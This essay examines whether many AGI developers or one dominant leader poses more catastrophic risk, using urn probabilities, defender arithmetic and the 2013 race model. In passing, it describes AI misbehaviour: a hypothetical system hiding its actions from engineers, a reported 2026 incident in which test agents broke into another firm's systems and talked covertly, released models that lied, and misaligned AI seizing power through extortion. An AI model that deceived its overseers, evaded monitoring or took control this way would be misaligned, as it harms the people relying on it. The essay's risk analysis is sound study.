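# Many Developers of Advanced AI or One in the Lead: Which Is More Dangerous?

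## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Several companies have said that they intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some researchers in AI safety and AI governance think a catastrophe is more likely if many organisations gain such systems at about the same time than if one careful developer is well ahead. Others think a single dominant developer is the greater danger.

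Two imaginary cases illustrate the disagreement. In the first, a company has an AI system that can do the work of its own researchers, and its nearest competitor needs another year to build one. During testing, the engineers find that the system hides some of its actions from them. The company can pause for six months to look for the cause and still be first. But during that year, nobody outside the company has a comparable system to check its claims or to resist its directors if they use the system for their own ends. In the second case, five companies reach the same point within weeks of one another. If the leading company finds the fault and pauses for two months, it falls to last place, and it cannot know whether the other four looked for the fault. But no company's directors control the only such system.

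People who think many developers are more dangerous give four main reasons. Each additional developer adds to the chance that somebody builds a system nobody can control. Developers in a race take less care, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) assumes that racing involves putting risk reduction behind the goal of being first. A developer whose lead is only a few weeks has no time for safety work, even if it wants to do it. And several owners of very powerful systems may use them against one another. The main reason for fearing a single leader is that one company or government could come to hold capabilities that nobody else can match or restrain.

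A remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse. Some people propose merging all AGI development into one project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a merger would relieve the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, but could also increase the risk from concentration of power, that is, from very few people controlling advanced AI and what it can do.

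### The technical terms

AGI has no agreed definition, so the number of developers who have it depends on the definition used. METR's *AGI*, a short paper from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collects a range of candidates. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind proposed a scale of five levels, on which ChatGPT and Gemini already counted as "Emerging AGI". Another definition sets a financial test of $100 billion in profits. METR adopts a strict definition, an AI system that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even complex projects that take months. At least two companies have had AGI for some time if the lowest level of DeepMind's scale is enough, but fewer have it by METR's standard, and possibly none.

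A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. The term is relative, so a system that hasn't changed stops being a frontier system once enough better ones appear.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems, which then do that research faster. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a loop in which AI could improve algorithms, the quality of specialised chips and the ability to manufacture those chips at scale. The result might be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They think the early stages are arguably already visible in AI engineering's reliance on coding agents. They also report the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

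The faster such a loop runs, the greater the advantage a lead of a given length brings. Suppose two developers' research output doubles at the same steady rate, and one developer is three months ahead. If output doubles once a year, the leader's output is about 19 per cent greater than the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's output is eight times as great, and if it doubles twice a month, 64 times. These growth rates are assumed, and nobody knows the real one, but the arithmetic explains why people who expect very fast self-improvement worry about gaps that would matter little in an ordinary industry.

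A misaligned system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the relevant intentions and values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AGI that does exactly what its owner orders is aligned with the owner but may still endanger everyone else. Fears of misaligned systems therefore need to be treated separately from fears of obedient systems controlled by people who would misuse them. People on each side of the dispute raise both fears.

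The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Having the best technology does not guarantee it. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) imagines an AI program whose copies together far outdo the rest of humanity. If different parties control the copies, the program is not acting as one strategic unit, and there may be nobody with a decisive advantage.

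The argument depends partly on whether the first AGI would bring such an advantage. The game-theoretic paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes it almost for granted that it would, and sets the payoff for whoever comes second at approximately zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the race is winner-takes-all. They argue that the first AGI might be harmless and a later, more powerful one misaligned, or that someone might misuse an aligned AGI years later, so building a safe system first would leave much of the danger in place.

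### How a capability spreads

Proliferation is growth in the number of actors who hold a capability, and AI can proliferate by four routes. The simplest is independent development, in which another organisation does its own research and trains its own system. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) observed that large organisations made most of the frontier progress, while smaller teams followed close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources.

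The other routes start from someone else's system. A trained AI model consists largely of its model weights, which are numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes their appeal as the ability to reuse, modify or adapt them. Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot take them back.

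A thief can get the same file without the developer's consent. A member of Katja Grace's reading group argued that a country defecting from a shared nuclear project still has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, while a defector from a shared AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives. Bergal also worried more broadly that organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long, partly because determined outsiders might extort information from researchers.

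The remaining route is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer needs a large number of the teacher's answers but not its weights, and a company that sells access to its model supplies such answers to its customers. The student may not perform as well as the teacher.

A leading developer has much more control over some of these routes than others. It can decline to publish its weights, spend heavily on security, and restrict who uses its model, though restricting use would lose it revenue. It can do little about independent development short of sabotage or an agreement that binds its competitors.

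### Number, lead and holders

Discussions of "many developers" or "one developer" tend to confuse three quantities: the number of developers at the frontier, the lead (how far ahead in time the first developer is of the second), and the number of actors who eventually have the capability. Four invented cases show how loosely these quantities can be related.

| Case | Developers at the frontier | Lead of the first | Eventual holders |
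|---|---|---|---|
| One company is far ahead and uses its system to stop everyone else | 1 | a year | 1 |
| One company is far ahead, then publishes its weights | 1 | a year, until it publishes | thousands |
| Five companies are nearly level, and governments keep all others out | 5 | weeks | 5 |
| Five companies are nearly level, and the first to achieve fast self-improvement shuts down the rest | 5 | weeks | 1 |

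The two companies that are a year ahead start from the same position but end at opposite extremes. The company that shuts down its four competitors starts in a race among five and ends with the monopoly that critics of a single developer fear.

The number of developers at the frontier and the length of the leader's lead are not completely independent. A developer a year ahead of everyone else is alone at the frontier on most definitions of "frontier", so a very long lead means the number is one. With shorter leads, the two can vary freely. Five developers may all be within two weeks of each other, or they may be spread over several months with one clearly ahead.

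Actual policy proposals also change these quantities in different directions. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines what would happen if the United States merged Western AGI development into one project. The number of Western developers would drop to one. The American lead over China might grow, because the merged project could pool its computing power, or shrink, because China could merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently, while bureaucracy slowed the American one. The number of eventual holders could also rise or fall, because a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but thieves would have stronger reasons to try. Forethought also concludes that faster American development could reduce racing, since a bigger lead leaves more time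 to pause later. That works only if the leader does pause, and Forethought concedes that pausing might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China.

The reasons for fear also depend on different quantities. The number of chances for failure depends on how many actors build or run dangerous systems. Shortage of time depends on the size of the lead, so two developers a day apart have as little slack as twenty would. Conflict between owners requires several actors to eventually hold the systems, regardless of how the race went. Unchecked power depends on the lead while it lasts and on the number of holders after that. So a finding that very few companies can afford to train a frontier system, for instance, would not show how many actors will end up with a copy.

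### Where the debate came from

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. In 2013, he, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of teams that trade safety for speed in a race to build AI. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* considered both a world that one agent controls and "multipolar" worlds in which none takes over.

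The chapter that Katja Grace summarised is about whether a single project will get to "dictate the future", which depends mainly on how far the first project is ahead of the second. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were ahead by a few months to a few years. A lead of that size would matter much more in a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence, because a project that started its climb only slightly later could still be far inferior when the leader finished.

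Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contributed a dissenting note to the same summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a technical advantage still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, and because it normally profits by selling what it has. He wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and added in the comments that even this would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. One commenter objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than the firm was to plunder the world unpunished. He accepted that a very fast jump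 in capability, especially one that surprised most of the world, would weaken his argument. Much of the disagreement about the lead is about how likely such a jump is.

Bergal's short 2020 post shifted attention from the lead to the number of developers. She thought discussion had focused on a few actors in an arms race, and instead described a world in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Four conditions would make this likely: safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI; software rather than computing power limits progress; individuals' access to computing power grows quickly while unsafe AGI needs little beyond existing techniques; and organisations cannot keep their software secret. She presented the scenario as an intuition extrapolated from the machine learning of the time, but each condition is a factual claim that later evidence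 can count against.

Seth Herd's 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that even AGIs that faithfully obey their owners would lead to disaster if enough owners had them, because the first to attack would probably win. By then, governments were also being discussed as possible developers. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues argue against a race to build AGI because the country that starts it may be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI.

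### What evidence there is

All the evidence is indirect, because no one has ever owned an AGI capable of sustained recursive self-improvement. Theorists can vary the number of developers and the size of the leader's lead, but their conclusions depend on what they assume about how developers behave. War games and experiments replace some of those assumptions with the choices of real participants in an invented crisis, and surveys record what experts expect. Measurements of today's AI industry show how many organisations are at the frontier and how quickly others catch up, and the industry's history includes cases in which competing companies had to decide what to do about a safety concern. Those figures and decisions come from a period in which people still direct most AI research, and fast self-improvement could change both.

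The closest precedent for the number of eventual holders is the history of nuclear weapons. Herd considers the nuclear standoff fairly similar to the situation he fears, and notes that humanity has survived it so far with only nine countries holding the weapons. Each of those countries needed fissile material to make a weapon, whereas anyone with suitable computers can run copied model weights.

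## Why more developers could mean more chances of disaster

One argument for having fewer developers does not depend on how they treat one another. Aaron Scher made it in a reply to Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's Forethought note on a single Western AGI project. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned. Every project draws at least one ball. If a single misaligned system can do harm that no number of aligned systems can undo, the safest policy is to draw as few balls as possible.

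Scher thinks racing increases the danger, because hurried developers build more systems and each one is more likely to be misaligned. But five developers who took all the time they wanted would still run the risk five times. He doubts that a short lead would help much, for example if one developer built an aligned system three months before another built a misaligned one. He would prefer a tightly controlled process in which people inspect each system before building another, and use the aligned ones for safety research so that later systems are more likely to be aligned.

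### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Let *p* be the chance that one project builds a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe, and let *n* be the number of projects. Each project avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*. If the projects succeed or fail independently, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Scher used 5 per cent as his example value for *p*. The total risk is then 5 per cent for one project, 23 per cent for five and 64 per cent for twenty. It passes 50 per cent at the fourteenth project.

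Even a much smaller *p* gives little protection if enough actors can build the system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the discussion of Bergal's post about a world where many people can build unsafe AGI. He found it plausible that an actor able to build an unaligned AGI would do so only about 1 per cent of the time, because of laws, ordinary caution, or smaller accidents that had made people afraid. On that assumption, somebody would build one if about 100 actors were able to. The formula gives a 63 per cent chance of this with 100 actors and an even chance with 69.

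Another commenter thought 1 per cent was too optimistic. He had talked to two people who considered building AGI an important personal goal. One thought it morally good for AGI to increase complexity in the universe, and the other was "prepared to walk over bodies" to build it. He admitted that two acquaintances were too few to generalize from, but Shah's figure was also a guess. If the true figure were 10 per cent, ten capable actors would bring the risk to 65 per cent.

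The formula counts each new system as a separate chance of disaster, and one developer can build many systems. A lone company that trains a new system every six months for ten years builds twenty. If each carries an independent 5 per cent risk, the company's total risk is 64 per cent, the same as for twenty companies that build one system each. Merging the projects therefore reduces the danger only if the merged project also builds fewer systems or checks them better. The series of new systems could also end early. One reply to Bergal was that there would probably never be 100 actors able to build AGI, because somebody would build it when only a couple could, and matters would then get much better or much worse very quickly.

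### Bostrom's urn and the unilateralist's curse

Scher borrowed the urn from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the balls are ideas and technologies. Most of those drawn so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. Stated precisely, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop small groups, states have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as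 the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His main illustration is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He expects many cities would be destroyed, because any large population includes some people who would destroy one out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. If only one in a million of those able to make the bomb has such motives, a handful of governments is unlikely to include one, but several million people almost certainly would.

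In one version of the urn, humanity draws a technology once and everybody then has to live with it. In Scher's version, each project draws its own AI system, so one developer's system may be safe while a rival's is not. The easy-bomb case is therefore about how many actors eventually hold the technology, whereas Scher's argument is about how many projects build new systems.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, reached the same formula from a different case. They imagined several well-meaning agents, any of whom can take a step on behalf of everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent estimates the value of the step with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step is therefore taken if even one agent overestimates its value by enough. In their example, the true value is −1 and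 the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so each agent has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent.

The unilateralist's curse arises from mistaken judgement, so better judgement can reduce it. The agents can share what they know, or each can demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not support the principle. Even if the principle is sound, it would not remove the risk that worries Scher, because five developers could all agree that a new system carries a 5 per cent risk and each could still take that risk. But the curse can add to the urn problem.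 If five developers each have a system of doubtful safety, the one most optimistic about its own system is likely to release first.

### When projects fail together

The 23 per cent for five projects depends on their failures being independent, and Scher called the draws only "somewhat independent". Developers that train similar models by similar methods may share the same blind spots. In the extreme case, all of them rely on the same safety method, so either every project fails or none does, and the total risk stays at 5 per cent however many projects there are.

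A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that the shared method is faulty and ruins every project, and that otherwise each project has a 2 per cent chance of making its own mistake. A single project's risk is still about 5 per cent. With five projects the total risk is 12 per cent, and with twenty it is 35 per cent.

Failures can also be correlated because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is easy and every project succeeds, and a 10 per cent chance that it is so hard that each project fails half the time. A single project again has a 5 per cent risk of failure. Adding projects cannot raise the risk that at least one fails above 10 per cent, because no project fails if alignment is easy.

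| Assumption about failures | 1 project | 5 projects | 20 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% each | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| One method shared by all | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% shared fault, 2% own mistakes | 5% | 12% | 35% |
| Alignment either easy or hard | 5% | 10% | 10% |

People who give a single figure for *p* rarely say which of these situations they mean. Someone who says "5 per cent" because alignment might turn out to be very hard should worry much less about the number of projects than someone who says it because they expect occasional engineering blunders.

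Similar systems might also cooperate. One commenter on Bergal's post expected AGIs built by the same training method to coordinate so well that they would act like a single agent, even if they had no information about one another's existence. He suspected that systems of different designs might do the same. Another commenter replied that developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this, since customers will not pay for a system that does not serve them. This commenter added that copies of one system can be set against each other, as some training methods already do.

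There is now a little evidence that AI agents from one developer can cooperate with each other. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. They communicated secretly on message boards, according to an essay in Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment. The essay attributes this to habits that training had rewarded, and notes that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The incident makes cooperation among one developer's agents more plausible, but it is not evidence of whether rival developers' agents would conspire, because all the agents were OpenAI's.

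### When other systems can defend

The argument so far assumes that any misaligned system would be fatal. Hadshar questioned this in her reply to Scher. She was more worried about a misaligned system with no equals than about one or several misaligned systems in a world that also contains powerful aligned ones. Extra projects add chances of failure, but they may also produce aligned systems that help defend against misaligned ones.

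Let *q* be the chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe despite the other systems. Each project's contribution to the risk falls from *p* to *pq*, and the total becomes

1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*.

Suppose that a lone misaligned system always causes a catastrophe, so a single project carries the full 5 per cent risk. Five projects with *q* at 10 per cent have a total risk of about 2.5 per cent, half that of the lone project. At the same *q*, the total stays below 5 per cent with up to ten projects. If *q* is 50 per cent, however, five projects bring the risk to 12 per cent.

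The break-even point is close to *q* = 1/*n*. Two projects are safer than one if the defenders stop a misaligned system at least half the time, five if they stop it about 80% of the time, and twenty if they stop it about 95% of the time. If people and ordinary institutions could sometimes stop a lone misaligned system, the defenders would have to succeed even more often for several projects to be safer than one.

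Moving from one project to two differs from later additions because it introduces the first defender. If *q* is 30 per cent, the risk is 5 per cent with one project, 3 per cent with two, and almost 9 per cent with six. In a later exchange with Scher, Davidson wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. He was also considering concentration of power and race dynamics, but the risk from misaligned systems alone can produce the same ranking.

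Shared failures weaken this defence. If a common fault makes all five systems misaligned, no aligned system remains to defend against them. In the mixed case above, with *q* at 10 per cent for a project's own mistakes, five projects have a total risk of 4 per cent, and the shared fault accounts for 3 of those 4 points. Projects that use different methods are more useful as defenders, though their failures are also closer to independent.

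### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

The size of *q* depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack with a technology compared with those needed to defend against it. Scher thinks the balance strongly favours attack. If some actors tried to destroy humanity and others with similar resources tried to protect it, he expects that humanity would be destroyed. People die easily and cannot be restored from a copy. They also care so much about their own lives and their families' that an AI system might gain control by threatening a fairly small number of them. He adds that terrorists often succeed and that, by his count, 8 per cent of US presidents were assassinated in office. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem to him to favour the attacker.

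These examples vary in strength. A president's murder shows that an attacker can get through very good protection once, but overpowering a whole society would be much harder. Scher accepts that killing everybody with current technology would be pretty hard, but argues that a misaligned system would not need to, because extortion could be enough for it to take power. The pandemic and weapons examples bear more directly on *q*, since one release of a bad enough pathogen could do worldwide damage before anyone had prepared a defence.

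Scher made a further argument in reply to someone who thought humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence. He expects superintelligent systems to produce about a century's technological progress in five years, including many lethal technologies. Aligned systems would have to find a defence against each of them in time. The urn formula applies here too, with weapons in place of projects. If ten such technologies appeared and the defenders had a 95 per cent chance of coping with each, the chance that at least one got past them would be 40 per cent. The defenders' chances could be better if one measure, such as physical protection of key infrastructure, worked against several weapons at once.

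On the other side, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, and treats detection as more important than prevention. Christiano examined the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that people with aligned AI systems can copy whatever strategy a misaligned system would use to gain influence. He listed several ways it could fail but concluded that it was broadly true, though Scher found the possible failures more convincing than the conclusion.

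Defenders may also have more resources in total. A commenter on Bergal's post imagined one AGI that costs $10 billion to deploy, 100 slightly weaker systems at $100 million each, and a million still weaker ones at $10,000 each. Each group costs $10 billion, so the two weaker groups together have twice the resources of the best system. He admitted that the argument fails if deployment is cheap compared with development, because the owner of the best system could then run many copies of it. The argument also works only if greater numbers can make up for lower quality, which depends on how quickly capability rises from one generation to the next.

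Even effective defences may not justify having many developers. Scher believes some would work, such as destroying advanced computing infrastructure, controlling who uses it, or banning advanced AI development by treaty. But he counts these as centralisation, since each puts somebody in charge of who may build what. Davidson uses the word more narrowly, to mean that only one project trains new base models. Scher would call several companies under one strict regulator "centralised", and Davidson would not, so part of their disagreement is about what the word means.

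### Whether one good project can save the rest

Davidson responded to the worry that one bad developer could bring disaster on everyone by suggesting that one good developer might prevent it. A single responsible developer could find an alignment method that works for very capable systems and share it. It could run experiments showing that standard training produces AI systems that seek power, which would alarm other developers and regulators. Or it could work out safety practices that are commercially viable, so that competitors could no longer claim they can't afford safety. He thought such evidence would be less likely to appear if only one of the top five companies, picked at random, remained.

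The formula also applies to good outcomes. If each project has a 20 per cent chance of finding a sound method, five independent projects have a 67 per cent chance that at least one finds it. If each finder shares the method only half the time, the chance that at least one project finds and shares it is 41 per cent. The method also has to arrive before the first fatal failure, and the other developers have to use it.

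Scher doubted that developers would share alignment methods, because a method could be valuable intellectual property and he had seen companies publish mostly safety research with no direct use in their products. He guessed that if developers did share an alignment solution, there was a 75 per cent chance that it would meaningfully change catastrophic risk. His figure was 30 per cent if they shared experimental evidence and 20 per cent if they shared best practices. He also predicted that fewer than 500 people could check a technical argument that a system was aligned. Davidson replied that few people can check most safety arguments, and that everyone else relies on a regulator or a specialist institute.

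They also disagreed about whether customers would reward safety. Davidson expected customers to prefer an aligned system, because a misaligned one might cheat them. Scher later pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and many customers, including himself, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted somewhat against his view. Customers' choices would help even less against a system that behaved well in everyday use and hid its misalignment.

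Davidson thinks the good apple wins by a large margin for current AI systems and those of the next few years. He accepts that the balance could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and able to design weapons that could end the world. In the formula, *q* is small while AI systems are weak and may become large later, so a number of projects that is safe now might not stay safe.

### Theft

More projects also give a thief more chances to steal model weights. In a made-up example, Scher gave a hacker a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a single centralised project. With three separate projects, Scher lowered the chance to 33 per cent for each, because the hacker has to divide the effort and each project is a less tempting target. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. To be as secure together as the single project, the three would each need to reduce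 the risk to about 21 per cent.

Security also varies between companies, and a thief can choose the least secure one, so the total risk of theft is at least as high as the risk at that company. But the least secure company may not have the best model. Scher treats each theft as equally harmful because he assumes that the projects have similar capabilities. He calls this a bad assumption, but advocates of several projects need it to argue that power would be balanced.

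Hadshar agreed that a single project would probably be more secure, but thought the relevant question was whether multiple projects could be secure enough. She expected that the US government could protect two to five projects at the fourth level of a five-level security scale, and perhaps at the fifth. She also noted that merging projects might not reduce the number of people who could be bribed or recruited as spies. In her example, three laboratories with 100 employees each become one national project with 1,000. A successful theft would increase the number of groups that have advanced AI, however many had developed it.

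### Invented inputs

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities for AGI. Scher admitted that his theft figures were made up, and Shah's 1 per cent and the 5 per cent in the urn example have no better basis. The essay in Breakthrough Journal objects generally to arguing about catastrophe this way. It calls for examining the actual pathways to disaster, and the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that only seem precise. It also disputes that there is clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, arguing that every prominent incident happened in tests designed to find the models' limits.

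That is a good reason to distrust a total such as 64 per cent. The objection is weaker against the comparison between one project and several, because the break-even value of *q* hardly depends on *p*. For five projects it is 20 per cent when *p* is 5 per cent, and only 26 per cent when *p* is 50 per cent. So people who disagree wildly about how likely misalignment is can still agree on how good the defenders would have to be. But they can only guess how good the defenders will be, and that guess can reverse the answer. When *p* is 5 per cent, one project carries a risk of 5 per cent, while five carry a total risk of about 1 per cent if *q* is 5 per cent and about 12 per cent if *q* is 50 per cent.

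## Mathematical models of a race between developers

In the urn arithmetic, each project's risk is a fixed number. In practice a developer chooses how careful to be, and its choice may depend on how many rivals it has and how close they are. Researchers have modeled this choice mathematically, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own.

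*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that several later papers extend or dispute. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

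A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, which corresponds to an enmity close to 1.

The parameter µ is the largest possible difference in capability between teams. Dropping all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score, so if µ is 4, a weak team often cannot win even by being reckless. If µ is 0.1, recklessness matters far more than capability. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, although funders could favour lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

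### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level *s*. To find *s*, suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut raises its score by ε and its chance of winning by ε/µ. If the team wins, its average payoff is *s*. If a rival wins, it is *s*(1 − *e*). Winning in place of a rival is therefore worth *se*, and the expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/µ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. In that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

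*s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, it is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. A team gains the same amount from skimping on safety in both cases, but a team with four rivals expects to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness only one time in five.

### When everybody knows

Now suppose every team knows every capability. Let Δ be the difference in capability between the first team and the second, and let *S* be the safety level the first team chooses. To overtake it, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below *S* − Δ, which is then its average payoff. If it accepts defeat, it gets *S*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if

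*S* − Δ > *S*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *S* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, before the second team has any reason to overtake. A leader 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 20 per cent if enmity is 1, 40 per cent if it is 0.5, and 100 per cent if it is 0.2.

The average gap between the best and second-best of *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1). If µ and *e* both equal 1, the average gap is 1/3 with two teams, which gives a risk of 67 per cent, and 1/6 with five teams, which gives a risk of 83 per cent.

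The number of teams affects this result only by changing the lead. If the third, fourth and fifth teams gave up, nothing would change, because the leader responds only to the second. Merging the two weakest teams would not help either, but merging the two best would, since the nearest rival would then be the team that had been third. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the actual lead does not affect their choices and only the number of teams matters.

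### When each team knows only its own capability

In the third case, which lies between these two, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues show that a team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risks than strong teams, which expect to win without them.

With enmity at 0.5, a team takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.5 when there are two teams, or at least 3 when there are five. If µ, the highest capability a team can have, is 1, no team can reach either threshold, so the winner always skips some precautions. The risk of disaster is then 56 per cent with two teams and 72 per cent with five. But if µ is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 per cent to 4.0 per cent.

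Armstrong and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that only weak teams take risks, and that a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. At µ = 4 this explanation needs a qualification. The chance that every team is below the threshold for taking risks is higher with five teams (24 per cent) than with two (14 per cent), because the threshold is twice as high. But the best of five such teams is usually only a little below it and gives up little safety. When the winner does take a risk, the risk averages 17 per cent with five teams and 33 per cent with two. The explanation applies without this qualification once µ is above about 4.8.

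The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | Own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | All capabilities | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Own capability | 56% | 72% |
| 1 | 0.5 | All capabilities | 42% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.5 | Own capability | 4.7% | 4.0% |
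| 4 | 0.5 | All capabilities | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but other changes can matter as much. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 between two teams that know both teams' capabilities lowers the risk from 67 to 42 per cent. With enmity at 0.5, five teams at µ = 4 pose less risk than two at µ = 1 if teams know only their own capability (4.0 per cent against 56) or every team's (27 per cent against 42). Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them, and think that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

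### What the 2013 model leaves out

Only the winner's system ever runs in this model, so the losers' systems do no harm even if their developers took no precautions. The model therefore cannot describe several AGIs existing together, whether they fight, defend against one another or fail independently as in the urn. The rise from 50 to 80 per cent comes entirely from the winner taking less care. The model also leaves out how many parties eventually hold advanced AI, because the race ends with the first AI.

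The teams also differ only in capability, which is assigned by chance. They have the same enmity and the same view of disaster, so a leader is more careful than its rivals only when its position allows it. People who hope that one careful developer will be well ahead are usually imagining a developer with unusual values, which the model doesn't include. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later extension of the model, points out that the original also assumes a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

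Finally, in the model, every increase in safety lowers a developer's score by exactly the same amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support for a conflict between safety and competitiveness, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But some safety work also makes a product more useful, and a developer would do that work even in a fierce race. If customers reward safety as much as Davidson expected, the conflict is weaker than the model assumes.

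### Spending a lead on safety

The rule that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity formalizes the argument that a developer can use its lead for safety work and still finish first. If complete safety took a year of work and enmity were 1, a three-month lead would leave time for a quarter of that work.

How much a delay improves safety depends on how quickly safety research progresses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his baseline, each month of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 8 per cent, so a six-month pause would reduce it by about 40 per cent. The benefit is smaller if the paused system is itself dangerous, because people are exposed to it for six months longer.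 Without progress in safety research, a delay could increase the total danger. The 8 per cent is an illustration rather than a measurement, because Gan obtained it by fitting his model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The timing of a pause also matters. In Gan's model, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A leader that used up its lead by pausing in the first year would have none left for those months.

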